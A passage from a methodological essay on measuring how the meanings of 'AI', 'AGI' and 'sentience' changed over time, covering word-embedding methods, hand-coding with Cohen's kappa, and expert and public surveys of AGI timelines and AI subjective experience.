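The third step is necessary because a model's coordinates are arbitrary. Two models trained on the same texts can give a word the same nearest neighbours but different coordinates, as *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014) explains. For example, a model with only two numbers per word might put "AI" at (0.9, 0.1). A second model of the same texts might produce the same map turned by ninety degrees, with "AI" at (−0.1, 0.9). The distances between words are the same in both models, but comparing the two positions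 of "AI" directly would wrongly suggest that its meaning had changed greatly.

Alignment turns one map until it fits the other as closely as possible. If X and Y are the tables of coordinates for the two periods, a program finds the rotation Q that minimizes the total squared difference between QX and Y across all the words they share. In this example, it would turn the second map back by ninety degrees and remove the apparent change. The procedure assumes that most words kept their meanings, so a word still out of place after the best rotation has probably come to be used alongside different words.

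Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two positions, seen from the origin. Suppose that after alignment "AI" has moved from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.8):

- Multiply the matching coordinates and add: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44.
- Find each position's distance from the origin: √(0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.906 and √(0.4² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.894.
- Divide the sum by the product of those lengths: 0.44 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.54.
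- Subtract from 1, which gives a cosine distance of about 0.46.

A distance of 0 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 1 means they are at right angles. Whether 0.46 is large depends on how far other words moved between the same two models.

Hamilton and colleagues tested the method on 28 historical shifts that linguists had already documented, such as "broadcast" moving from scattering seed to transmitting radio. On a huge collection of digitized books, the best type of model got the direction of every shift right. When it was used to find changes that had not been specified in advance, the researchers judged that only seven of the ten words it ranked as having changed most between the 1900s and the 1990s had genuinely changed. One of the others, "romance", ranked highly because the texts of some novels included the advertisements on their covers. Researchers can therefore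 trust the method more for checking a suspected change than for finding new ones.

### A separate vector for each occurrence

The procedure above gives "AI" one position per period, which averages everything people meant by it. Newer methods use a language model to compute a separate vector for each occurrence of the word, based on the sentence it appears in. Researchers can then group the vectors into senses, or measure how far the vectors from one period are from those of another.

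Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova (2026), in *DHPLT*, took up to a thousand random occurrences of each word from web pages in three periods, and calculated the average distance between occurrences from different periods:

| Periods compared | "AI" | "Remote" | "Legislative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 and 2020–2021 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 2020–2021 and 2024 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 2011–2015 and 2024 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

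"Legislative" hardly changed its meaning in those years, so ordinary variation between sentences produces a distance of about 0.4. Only the amount by which the distance for "AI" exceeds this baseline indicates a change in meaning. On this measure, the meaning of "AI" changed more before 2021 than in the years when ChatGPT appeared.

Fedorova's team also used a language model to generate words that could replace "AI" in each sentence. For 2024 these included "censorship", "scammers" and "capitalism", which the team read as a turn from optimism to pessimism. A weakness of both techniques is that the language model was trained on texts from every period, so its output for a sentence from 2012 may reflect later events or include a name that did not yet exist.

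### Findings on "intelligence", "AI" and research vocabulary

Rudolph and Blei (2017), in *Dynamic Bernoulli Embeddings for Language Evolution*, tracked the word "intelligence" in abstracts of computing papers from 1951 to 2014 and US Senate speeches from 1858 to 2009. In the abstracts, its meaning shifted from government intelligence, meaning secret information, to human cognition and then to artificial intelligence. In the Senate speeches, it shifted from a quality of the mind to government intelligence. Averaging across both collections would have hidden these opposite shifts.

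Rudolph and Blei trained all the periods together, rather than training separate models and rotating them, and allowed each word to drift only a little from one period to the next. This yields an estimate even for years with almost no data, which is useful but can mislead. The computing abstracts from 1953 contain only 471 words in total, so a word's position in that year must come largely from the surrounding years. "Iraq" is missing from 64 of the 76 periods in the Senate speeches, yet the model gives it neighbouring words in all of them. Those for 1858 include "Yugoslavia", a country founded sixty years later. A smooth curve for "AGI" that reached back into the 1990s would be suspect for the same reason.

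For "AI", Fedorova and colleagues aligned one model per period, each trained on a million English web pages. These were the five nearest neighbours:

| 2011–2015 | 2020–2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| multiplayer | chatbots | generative |
| NPCs (non-player characters) | IoT (internet of things) | AI's |
| RPG (role-playing game) | robotics | GenAI |
| animations | RPA (robotic process automation) | ChatGPT |
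| FPS (first-person shooter) | intelligence | LLMs (large language models) |

In the early 2010s, then, people writing "AI" on the web were mostly discussing the software that controls characters in video games. The Spanish abbreviation "IA" followed a similar path, from gaming to "generativa" and "ChatGPT". Each page is dated by when a crawler, a program that collects web pages, downloaded it. A page downloaded in 2024 may be years older, which should blur the differences between periods, but the pattern is still clear. The crawlers may also have visited more gaming sites in the early years, which would exaggerate the shift. The Spanish result does not rule this out because it comes from the same crawls.

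Zhu, Xu and Rudzicz (2020), in *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field*, looked for changes within AI research, using 37,464 papers posted between 2007 and 2016 on arXiv, an online archive. They placed each word on a scale between two reference words whose meanings they expected to be more stable. To find a word's position, they divided its similarity to one reference word by its similarity to the other and took the logarithm of the result. If "deep" had a similarity of 0.4 to "rigorous" and 0.2 to "neural", its position would be log 2, or 0.69. If the two similarities later swapped, its position would be −0.69.

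"Deep" moved from "rigorous" towards "neural", with a clear jump in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet became famous for recognising images. "Learn" moved away from "know" and towards "predict". Researchers had begun to use the word for a procedure that adjusts a program's numbers, a technical narrowing similar to that of "sentient" in the Pong experiment. When Zhu's team repeated the analysis with the papers grouped into two-year periods, 90% of the 40 trends kept their direction. The team classed the results for four words, including "better" and "fewer", as unreliable because they reversed under checks of this kind.

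### New neighbours and new definitions

The words that appear near a given word can change over time, even when its definition doesn't. Rudolph and Blei give examples with and without a change in definition. In 1858 "computer" meant a person who did calculations, and it appeared near "draftsman" and "bookkeeper". It now means a machine. "Values" has long meant both quantities and moral principles, but senators came to talk more about the principles. "Iraq" always named the same place, yet its usage changed more than that of any other word in the Senate speeches. The words around it changed because wars broke out there.

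The shift in the use of "AI" from games to chatbots looks most like the shifts in "values" or "Iraq". A game designer in 2012 and a journalist in 2024 could have given the same dictionary definition of artificial intelligence while having different products in mind. The neighbouring words in the table cannot show whether one of them would have required more of a machine than the other before calling it intelligent.

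Disputes about how capable AGI must be, and compared with whom, are the hardest to detect, because "AGI will match the median adult" and "AGI will match the best adult" would give "AGI" nearly the same position. Conversely, a surge in articles about data centres would move "AGI" towards "electricity" without changing anyone's definition.

### Errors that look like change

Rare words have unstable positions. If a word occurs only ten times in a period, its vector depends heavily on which ten sentences happened to be in the collection. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues used only the thousand most frequent words, which would almost certainly have excluded "AGI". The Russian abbreviation for AI was too rare in 2011–2015 for Fedorova's model to include it. *Subdiffusive semantic evolution in Indo-European languages* (2022) trained 80 models for each period and averaged them. This removes the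 randomness of training, but not the uncertainty from having only ten sentences.

A change in frequency can therefore look like a change of meaning. "AGI" was rare and later became common, so its early position would be mostly noise and its later position fairly accurate, and the distance between them would look like a shift in meaning. Hamilton and colleagues proposed a law that frequent words change meaning more slowly. Kutuzov and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Haim Dubossarsky and others that cast doubt on it. Dubossarsky's team shuffled the texts so that every "period" contained the same mixture of dates, and in another test compared repeated samples from a single year. Neither set of texts could contain any real change over time, but the same pattern appeared in both. Anyone who measures the drift of "AGI" can apply the same control and subtract the drift that remains after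 shuffling.

A changing mix of sources has a similar effect. When Hamilton's team ranked words in the full collection of digitized books, scientific terms dominated the list because the later books included more science, so the team switched to fiction. The effect can be large. Suppose that 80% of research papers and 20% of newspaper articles use "AGI" for a set of mental abilities, and that neither figure changes. If papers fall from three quarters of the collection to one quarter, the share of all texts using "AGI" this way drops from 65% to 35%.

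"AGI" is also ambiguous, because in the United States it abbreviates adjusted gross income, the figure on a tax return that determines many deductions. A model that gives each word one position would average the two senses. In older newspapers the word's nearest neighbours might well be "taxpayer" and "deduction", and the arrival of "superintelligence" would look like a large change of meaning, although accountants and AI researchers had each gone on using their own term. Yao and colleagues found a real case of this kind in the New York Times, where "apple" moved from fruit to technology between 1990 and 2016, with a brief detour in 1994, when the company replaced its chief executive. Keeping only texts that spell out "artificial general intelligence" at least once would remove most of the tax articles, but it would also exclude writers who expect readers to know the abbreviation.

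### Hand-coding definitions

In hand-coding, people read each passage and record its features on a form. For a definition of AGI, the form would have separate fields for what is measured, the threshold, the comparator and the test conditions. If a passage doesn't state one of these, readers record that it is missing instead of guessing.

*AI-Mediated Self* (2026) examined what "the self", a concept as vague as AGI, meant in 102 papers. Where a paper gave no definition, the researchers inferred one from its theory and what it measured. One of the three researchers read every paper in three rounds, and all three met weekly for eleven weeks to discuss doubtful cases and revise the categories. Such inference is riskier for AGI, because a journalist who reports a test score may not believe that the test defines general intelligence. Inferred definitions should therefore go in a separate column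 from stated ones.

Two people should code the same passages independently, because a category that only its inventor can apply is of little use. The percentage of passages on which they agree is a poor measure, since they would agree on some by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two readers judge whether each passage states a threshold. Each says yes half the time, and they agree on 80% of passages. By chance, both would say yes to a quarter of the passages and both would say no to another quarter, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6, which means the readers achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

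Two studies from 2026 show how much kappa can differ when raw agreement is almost identical. In *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), two reviewers sorted 262 papers into categories and agreed on 86.3%, with a kappa of 0.81. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts judged whether 908 comments on scientific papers were correct and agreed on 85.8%, with a kappa of only 0.28. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 27% agreement in the first study and 80% in the second, where the experts considered most of the comments correct. Kappa can understate agreement when most items fall into one category, and an alternative statistic gave the same experts 0.82. A study should therefore publish the number of passages in each category along with kappa. This will matter for AGI if most passages state no test conditions, as seems likely.

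Language models could read the texts far faster, but their judgements need the same check. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) had two people and two chatbots rate the relevance of 280 papers. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.31 between the two people and ranged from −0.01 to 0.17 between a person and a chatbot. Judging relevance is more subjective than judging whether a sentence names a comparator, and newer models may do better. A project could test a model by having it code a few hundred passages that people had already coded.

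### Existing studies of "AGI" and "sentience"

No good study appears to have traced the definition of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "sentience" through a large body of text over time. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes the body of large-scale research on AI discourse as still relatively small. The study combined topic models of millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 with 57 interviews of AI professionals. One debate it identified was whether an AI system is a passive tool or a humanlike "digital mind". A person can hold either view without saying what would count as sentience or AGI.

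Aguilera Briones's grouping of definitions is the closest thing to a hand-coded study of AGI. Aguilera Briones placed each definition that combined several units of measurement in the family of its main unit and noted that it was a hybrid. A second reader might well choose a different main unit.

For sentience, the nearest equivalent is a review of research on animals. Proctor, Carder and Cornish (2013), in *Searching for Animal Sentience*, searched two databases for papers from 1990 to 2012 using 174 keywords, such as "pain" and "pleasure", and kept 2,562 papers that used a keyword for an animal's subjective state. Their agreement exceeded 95% in every test, but they did not report kappa. They used keywords to avoid the many competing definitions of sentience, so the review shows which feelings scientists attributed to animals, not what scientists meant by "sentience". None of the papers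 had the main aim of studying sentience. Most reported research for human benefit, such as drug research, in which scientists assumed that the animals could feel.

Later reviews applied the same approach to other animals. *A Kettle of Fish* found that papers on fish had multiplied between 1990 and 2020, and separated those that assumed a feeling from those that tested for it. *Given the Cold Shoulder*, on reptiles, dropped nine of the original keywords because they concerned personality and cognition instead of sentience. That was probably an improvement, but it means the researchers' own idea of sentience had narrowed, so differences in totals between the reviews would reflect that change as well as changes in the science.

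### A feasible design

A study of the term "AGI" could take separate samples from abstracts of AI papers, a fixed list of newspapers, company announcements and one long-running discussion forum. It could divide each source into five periods: 2007–2014, 2015–2019, 2020 to November 2022 (when ChatGPT appeared), December 2022 to 2024, and 2025–2026. Taking 100 random passages from each source in each period would give 2,000 passages. If two readers each spent five minutes on every passage, they would need about 330 hours between them.

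The passages should be a random sample of all those that use the term for AI. Searching for phrases such as "AGI is defined as" would select unusually careful writers and understate the proportion who never state a threshold, which is also worth knowing. Readers would work from copies with dates and product names removed, so that a name such as "GPT-4" did not reveal the year. They would also note whether the writer was asserting a definition, quoting someone else's or rejecting it. If company announcements from before 2015 contain fewer than 100 passages, as they may, the study should report the gap and not fill it with an estimate.

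The study should report results for each source first, then an average that weights the sources equally in every period. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so the study could detect a large shift from, say, matching humans to exceeding them, but not a small one. Embeddings from the full collections would be a useful supplement if the researchers used equal numbers of occurrences per period, repeated the training with different random starts, and ran the same analysis on shuffled dates.

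The same design would work for "sentience" with different fields on the form: responsiveness, good or bad experience, any experience, intelligence, selfhood, or no clear sense. The sources would need to include animal welfare journals and science fiction magazines as well as news about AI. The design could also test the impression that the public argument moved from "sentient" to "conscious" between the debates over LaMDA and Claude. Researchers would count how often each word appears in articles about machine minds, then have readers check whether people who wrote "conscious" in 2026 meant what others had meant by "sentient" in 2022.

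## What surveys show about how experts and the public use the terms

Writers seldom state every part of a definition, but survey researchers can ask people what a word means to them. They can also give different groups different definitions and compare the answers, or repeat a question in the same words over several years. Most surveys about AGI supply a definition, because averaging forecasts of different things makes little sense. These surveys therefore show how people respond to a given definition, but rarely which definition they would have chosen.

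### What people have in mind

At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, one attendee asked people in the hall if they knew what AGI stands for. Of the 38 who answered, 24 (63%) answered correctly. Most of the others said no, and a few guessed "artificial generative intelligence". The count was informal, and passers-by are not a random sample. Even a random sample of 38 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The attendee also deliberately did not ask what AGI means, so a person could answer correctly without having a definition in mind. Still, the count is a reason not to assume that everyone at an AI conference uses the term.

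The public has no single picture of AI either. In August 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 Americans which of ten things they thought of first when they thought of AI. The most common answer was robotic automation systems (20%), followed by text-generation tools (13%) and customer-support chatbots (10%). People aged 45 and over were most likely to think of robotics, and younger adults of text generation. In a second poll, YouGov listed ten technologies that could all count as AI and asked which ones were examples of AI. 76% of respondents chose a chatbot that answers customers' questions, 69% a self-driving car, and 46% a fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep.

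These differences can affect the headline result of a poll. Two polls from 2025 seemed to disagree about American opinion, as the pollster Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes. Ipsos found people almost evenly split on whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, with 42% on one side and 41% on the other. Pew found 50% more concerned about AI and only 10% more excited. On 30 October 2025 Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 US adults, then had an AI interviewer ask them what they had been picturing. Overall, 50% agreed with the statement and 20% disagreed, but the two main groups gave nearly opposite answers:

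| What respondents considered | Share of sample | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals, such as saving time | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society, such as job losses | 36% | 31% | 39% |

The overall figure depends on the sizes of the groups as well as their opinions. If the second group grew to 60% of the population and each group answered as before, total agreement would fall to 0.4 × 62% + 0.6 × 31%, or about 43%. A newspaper might report that Americans had turned against AI, although the only change would be in which aspect of AI they were thinking about.

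Second Raven's basic finding, that people who answer the same question may be judging different things, fits YouGov's results. But its conclusion that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers is too strong. The interviewer asked what they had in mind only after they had answered, so someone who already disliked AI may have brought up job losses to explain why. The replication was also loose, since only half as many people disagreed as in the Ipsos poll.

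Surveys that repeat a question over time have the same problem. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the worldwide share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Some of that rise could come from people picturing different products in 2025 than in 2024.

### Every task and every occupation

A survey of AI researchers from October 2023 shows how much answers can depend on the definition supplied. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) invited people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and 2,778 took part. Each person received a random selection of the questions to keep the survey short.

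One question (1,714 answers) was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another (774 answers) was about full automation of labour (FAOL), which is reached "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were asked to disregard anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

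Grace's team had asked the same two questions in 2016 and 2022. These are the years by which the combined forecast gave each event a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The researchers expected machines to take about 70 years longer to become able to do every job than to become able to do every task. This gap is strange because an occupation is presumably either one large task or a bundle of smaller ones, so machines that could do every task could do every job. Two people citing the same survey could give 2047 and 2116 as the date when machines will outperform humans at everything.

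Grace and colleagues do not know why the two questions drew different answers, but they point out two differences in how they were asked. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to consider when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may not have thought of physical work until they read about occupations, or may have been forecasting adoption despite the instruction not to. The examples seem a likely cause, because picturing a surgeon at work brings to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Researchers could test this by putting the general question first for half the respondents.

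The wording stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, so the 13-year shift in the HLMI date is more likely to reflect new beliefs than a new definition. But the dates for 32 specific tasks that HLMI includes, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model, moved earlier by only one year on average. Most of those tasks were already expected soon, which limits how far their dates could move.

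The newest of these figures reflect what researchers thought in October 2023. Survey figures can also be misquoted. For example, *Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey of experts on digital minds, gives the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2050 instead of 2060, but still reports a shift of 13 years.

### Years, probabilities and averages

Grace's team also varied the form of the question. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half estimated the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away, in 2040, in the first group's answers and 34 years away, in 2057, in the second group's.

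The two groups were random halves of the same sample and read the same definition, so the difference in their answers came from the form of the question. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, and the published date of 2047 gives them equal weight. The 17-year difference is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although both halves of the 2023 sample gave earlier dates than the combined 2022 forecast.

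Grace's team arrived at 2047 by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. People often mistake this for the median respondent's forecast. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, although only one of the three thinks HLMI more likely than not by then. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

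Wording can have far larger effects on estimates of small probabilities. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others gave it as "1 in X" after seeing example odds for rare events. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), this changed the estimate by a factor of 750,000, which would turn 5% into about one in 15 million. Forecasts of AGI don't involve such small probabilities, so wording probably affects them less.

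### Who answers

People who find AGI exciting or frightening are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. In a still-cited 2012–2013 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, 72 of the 170 respondents were participants in a conference on AGI, the largest group in the sample. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, adds that this group was also the most likely to reply, and that only 29 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI.

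A more recent example is a survey on the website AI Digest, which drew 421 respondents between November 2024 and January 2025 (*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 2025). Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which describes them roughly as junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. Their date is 17 years earlier than the one from Grace's survey a year before. Some may have changed their minds as AI improved, but much of the difference probably comes from who chose to take part.

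Grace's team tried to limit this effect. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and respondents received $50, which attracted people with little interest in the subject. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, only 10.3% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. The 15% response rate still leaves room for bias. People who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else and were less likely to reply, which makes the published date too late.

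### Expert surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a separate survey of 475 AI researchers. According to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. We can infer little from this about when they expect AGI, because a researcher who rejects scaling could still expect it within ten years by some other route.

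The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting events. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

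Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's date for AGI as 2050 and the median superforecaster's as 2047. The expert date is close to the 2047 in Grace's survey, but the two surveys define their terms very differently. The institute's AGI needs no physical skills, can fail at a tenth of the tasks and can cost more than people do, whereas Grace's HLMI must do every task and cost less than people. The institute's definition is stricter in requiring AGI to be on sale, since HLMI only has to be feasible.

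The 2050 date also assumes that AGI will exist before 2100. Experts first gave the probability of that, with a median of 80%, and then said when AGI would arrive if it did. Someone who held both median views would see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%). On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, which is 60% overall (80% of 75%), so the overall chance would reach 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

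The experts forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, not when it would first exist. This criterion makes the question possible to settle, but each forecast then combines a prediction about machines with a prediction about how other experts will judge them. An expert might expect a qualifying system in 2035, followed by a decade of argument over whether it qualifies.

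In a similar question in an earlier round, the institute had asked experts to estimate what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario. The institute's report presented the average estimate, 23%, as the scenario's probability. That is a different quantity, since someone who is certain that progress will be slow may still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After critics objected, the institute changed the report to match the question.

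Even the institute's account of the 2026 results defines AGI in two ways. The main text uses the 90th percentile of professionals as the standard, but a footnote requires exceeding "the top human performance" on most non-physical work. Respondents saw the first definition, so a journalist who read only the footnote would report much too high a threshold.

The panel's best evidence about changing beliefs comes from a question members answered in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. They rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Because the same people answered the same question, changes in sample or wording cannot explain the rise. But the surveys were only nine months apart, and few questions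 about AGI have stayed identical for much longer.

### Public surveys on advanced AI

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 for what is now the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks "better than the median human (today) at each task". GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that the median respondent saw a 54% chance of such machines existing by 2028. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using the method from Grace's 2016 expert survey, the public predicted a 50% chance by 2026, while the experts predicted a 50% chance by 2061.

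The public and the experts had read different definitions, but Zhang and Dafoe did not think this explained the gap. They reasoned that the gap was so large, and that an online pilot in July 2017 had given similar results with another definition. The pilot asked about "human-level AI", meaning computer systems that work "with the intelligence of an average human being". Its median respondent gave a 44% chance by 2027 and 62% by 2037, compared with 54% by 2028 and 70% by 2038 in the main survey.

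This comparison is weaker than an experiment because the two groups came from different sources a year apart, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the definition from that of the sample. GovAI also describes the pilot's definition as the one from Grace's survey, but the wording it prints is much less demanding. Grace's respondents had to imagine machines that beat human workers at every task, while the pilot's only had to imagine a program as capable as an average person. The results suggest that ordinary respondents pay little attention to the difference between two moderate definitions, but they do not establish how the public would have answered under Grace's stricter one.

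The comparator in the main survey is lower than it sounds. The median human at heart surgery is someone who has never performed it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of AI researchers, has a stricter version in which machines must outperform the median person paid to do each task. In that version HLMI stands for "human-level machine intelligence". The same survey also has a question with Grace's definition, in which HLMI stands for "high-level machine intelligence". Anyone who collects forecasts of "HLMI" therefore has to check the definition behind each one:

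| Survey | What machines must do | Comparator | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2017 pilot, human-level AI | Tasks and decisions in general | An average human | 44% by 2027 |
| US public, 2018, HLMI | Almost all economically relevant tasks | The median human at each task | 50% by 2026 |
| AI researchers, 2023, HLMI | Every task, more cheaply | Human workers | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023, FAOL | Every occupation, more cheaply | Human workers | 50% by 2116 |
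| Expert panel, 2026, AGI | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | A professional at the 90th percentile | 80% before 2100; if so, median date 2050 |

Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, used the same short survey in 2021 and 2023 to ask American adults whether they agreed that AGI was possible to build, that it should be built, and that it should have the same rights as a human being. By 2023, respondents agreed more strongly that AGI was possible and less strongly that anyone should build it. Most had already rejected equal rights in 2021, and disagreement grew stronger by 2023.

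The three answers moved in different directions, so people were not simply becoming more favourable or more hostile to AGI. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys and could have affected the answers in two ways. People may have kept the same idea of AGI but decided it was easier to build than they had thought. Or they may have started to picture something like ChatGPT, which they knew was possible because they had used it, and to which few people would give the rights of a human being. Agreement with fixed statements does not show which explanation is right, but asking respondents to describe the AGI they had in mind would help.

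### Surveys about AI sentience

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They asked about "subjective experience", defined as the ability to experience the world "from a single point of view", including perceptions (such as sights and sounds) and feelings (such as pleasure and pain). They chose this term to cover both consciousness and sentience in Birch's narrow sense, so the answers do not show how many people expect machines to suffer.

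As in Grace's survey, some respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates and others gave dates for fixed probabilities. A separate question concerned the chance that AI would never have subjective experience. The median answers were:

| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI already had it in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Date with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
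| Date with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that AI will never have it | 10% | 25% |

The public gave conflicting forecasts of when machines will have experiences. People who gave probabilities put the chance at 60% by 2100, while those who gave dates expected it to reach 90% by 2075. The second group could not answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues think may have made its dates too early. When they fitted curves to all the answers, they found no significant difference in the median forecast between the two forms of the question, unlike in Grace's survey. The form of the question seems to have mattered most at high probabilities, where forecasts depend most on whether people doubt that machines could ever have experiences.

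Respondents said whether an AI would need subjective experience to perform certain tasks as well as a human, which comes close to showing what they mean by advanced AI. Most of the public thought it would need subjective experience to do the work of a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. No more than half of the researchers thought so for any task. If a journalist writes that AGI will do the work of judges and therapists, many readers may therefore assume that it has feelings, which most researchers would not.

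The 2024 figures also show how the same opinions can produce opposite headlines. The public's median answer was 5%, so at least half of respondents gave 5% or more, and at least half gave 5% or less. A journalist could accurately write "Most Americans see some chance that AI already has experiences." But someone who puts the chance at 5% would presumably answer no if a pollster asked whether AI has experiences, so "Most Americans think AI has no experiences" would also be fair. Another journalist could cite the mean, which was 16% because a minority gave much higher figures.

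Rating scales cause a similar problem. Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's consciousness from 0 (none) to 100 (as much as a human), and 30 choose 0, 50 choose between 1 and 20, and 20 choose above 50. A researcher could report that 70% attribute some consciousness to the chatbot. If the question were yes-or-no, the 50 people near the bottom might well say no, and the figure would be 20%. A rating of 5 is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the chatbot has a faint kind of experience, that there is a small chance it has full experience, or that the respondent was reluctant to choose the end of the scale.

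Two well-known sources on public opinion use different questions. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) had people rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience on a scale, while the repeated Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asks directly whether any existing AI is sentient. Dreksler and colleagues cite both among studies in which people doubted that current systems had experiences but did not rule it out for the future. In AIMS, a majority favoured banning the development of sentient AI, whereas in Dreksler and colleagues' own survey 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience. This may be because people find "sentient" more alarming than "subjective experience", but the samples, dates and proposals also differed.

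In *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, Caviola (2025) reviews the research on public attitudes and uses "sentience" in the same narrow sense as Birch. Caviola finds that people are still highly sceptical about AI sentience, but warns that their views may be easy to change because many have not thought much about it. Caviola recommends starting long-running surveys now so that later researchers have a baseline.

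Surveys about AI sentience should specify the kind of system. Caviola suggests that people may come to believe that sociable chatbots are sentient and that equally advanced systems working out of sight are not. If a question mentioned only "AI", and respondents began to picture a companion chatbot instead of a factory robot, belief in AI sentience would appear to rise even if nobody had changed their mind about either machine.

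## What counts as human: definitions and experiments

"Human" has three meanings in arguments about AI. In "human-level AI" it refers to the people whose results a machine has to match. In "what makes us human" it refers to whatever sets people apart from animals and machines. In "AI should benefit humanity" it refers to people as a group, which AI could help, harm or wipe out. Each meaning can change without the others. For example, deciding that humour matters more than logic to being human does not change the score a machine needs to match an average accountant.

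### Five comparators and one machine

Suppose, with invented scores out of 100, that a machine takes three tests: drafting a contract, diagnosing illnesses from case notes, and learning an unfamiliar game. It scores 80, 76 and 60, an average of 72. Whether that is human-level depends on the comparator:

| Comparator | Contract | Diagnosis | New game | Average | Machine at least as good on every test? | Machine at least as good on average? |
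|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled adult | 20 | 10 | 48 | 26 | Yes | Yes |
| Well-educated adult | 45 | 30 | 57 | 44 | Yes | Yes |
| Median skilled worker in each field | 70 | 70 | 64 | 68 | No | Yes |
| Best expert in each field | 96 | 95 | 91 | 94 | No | No |
| All humans together | 98 | 97 | 96 | 97 | No | No |

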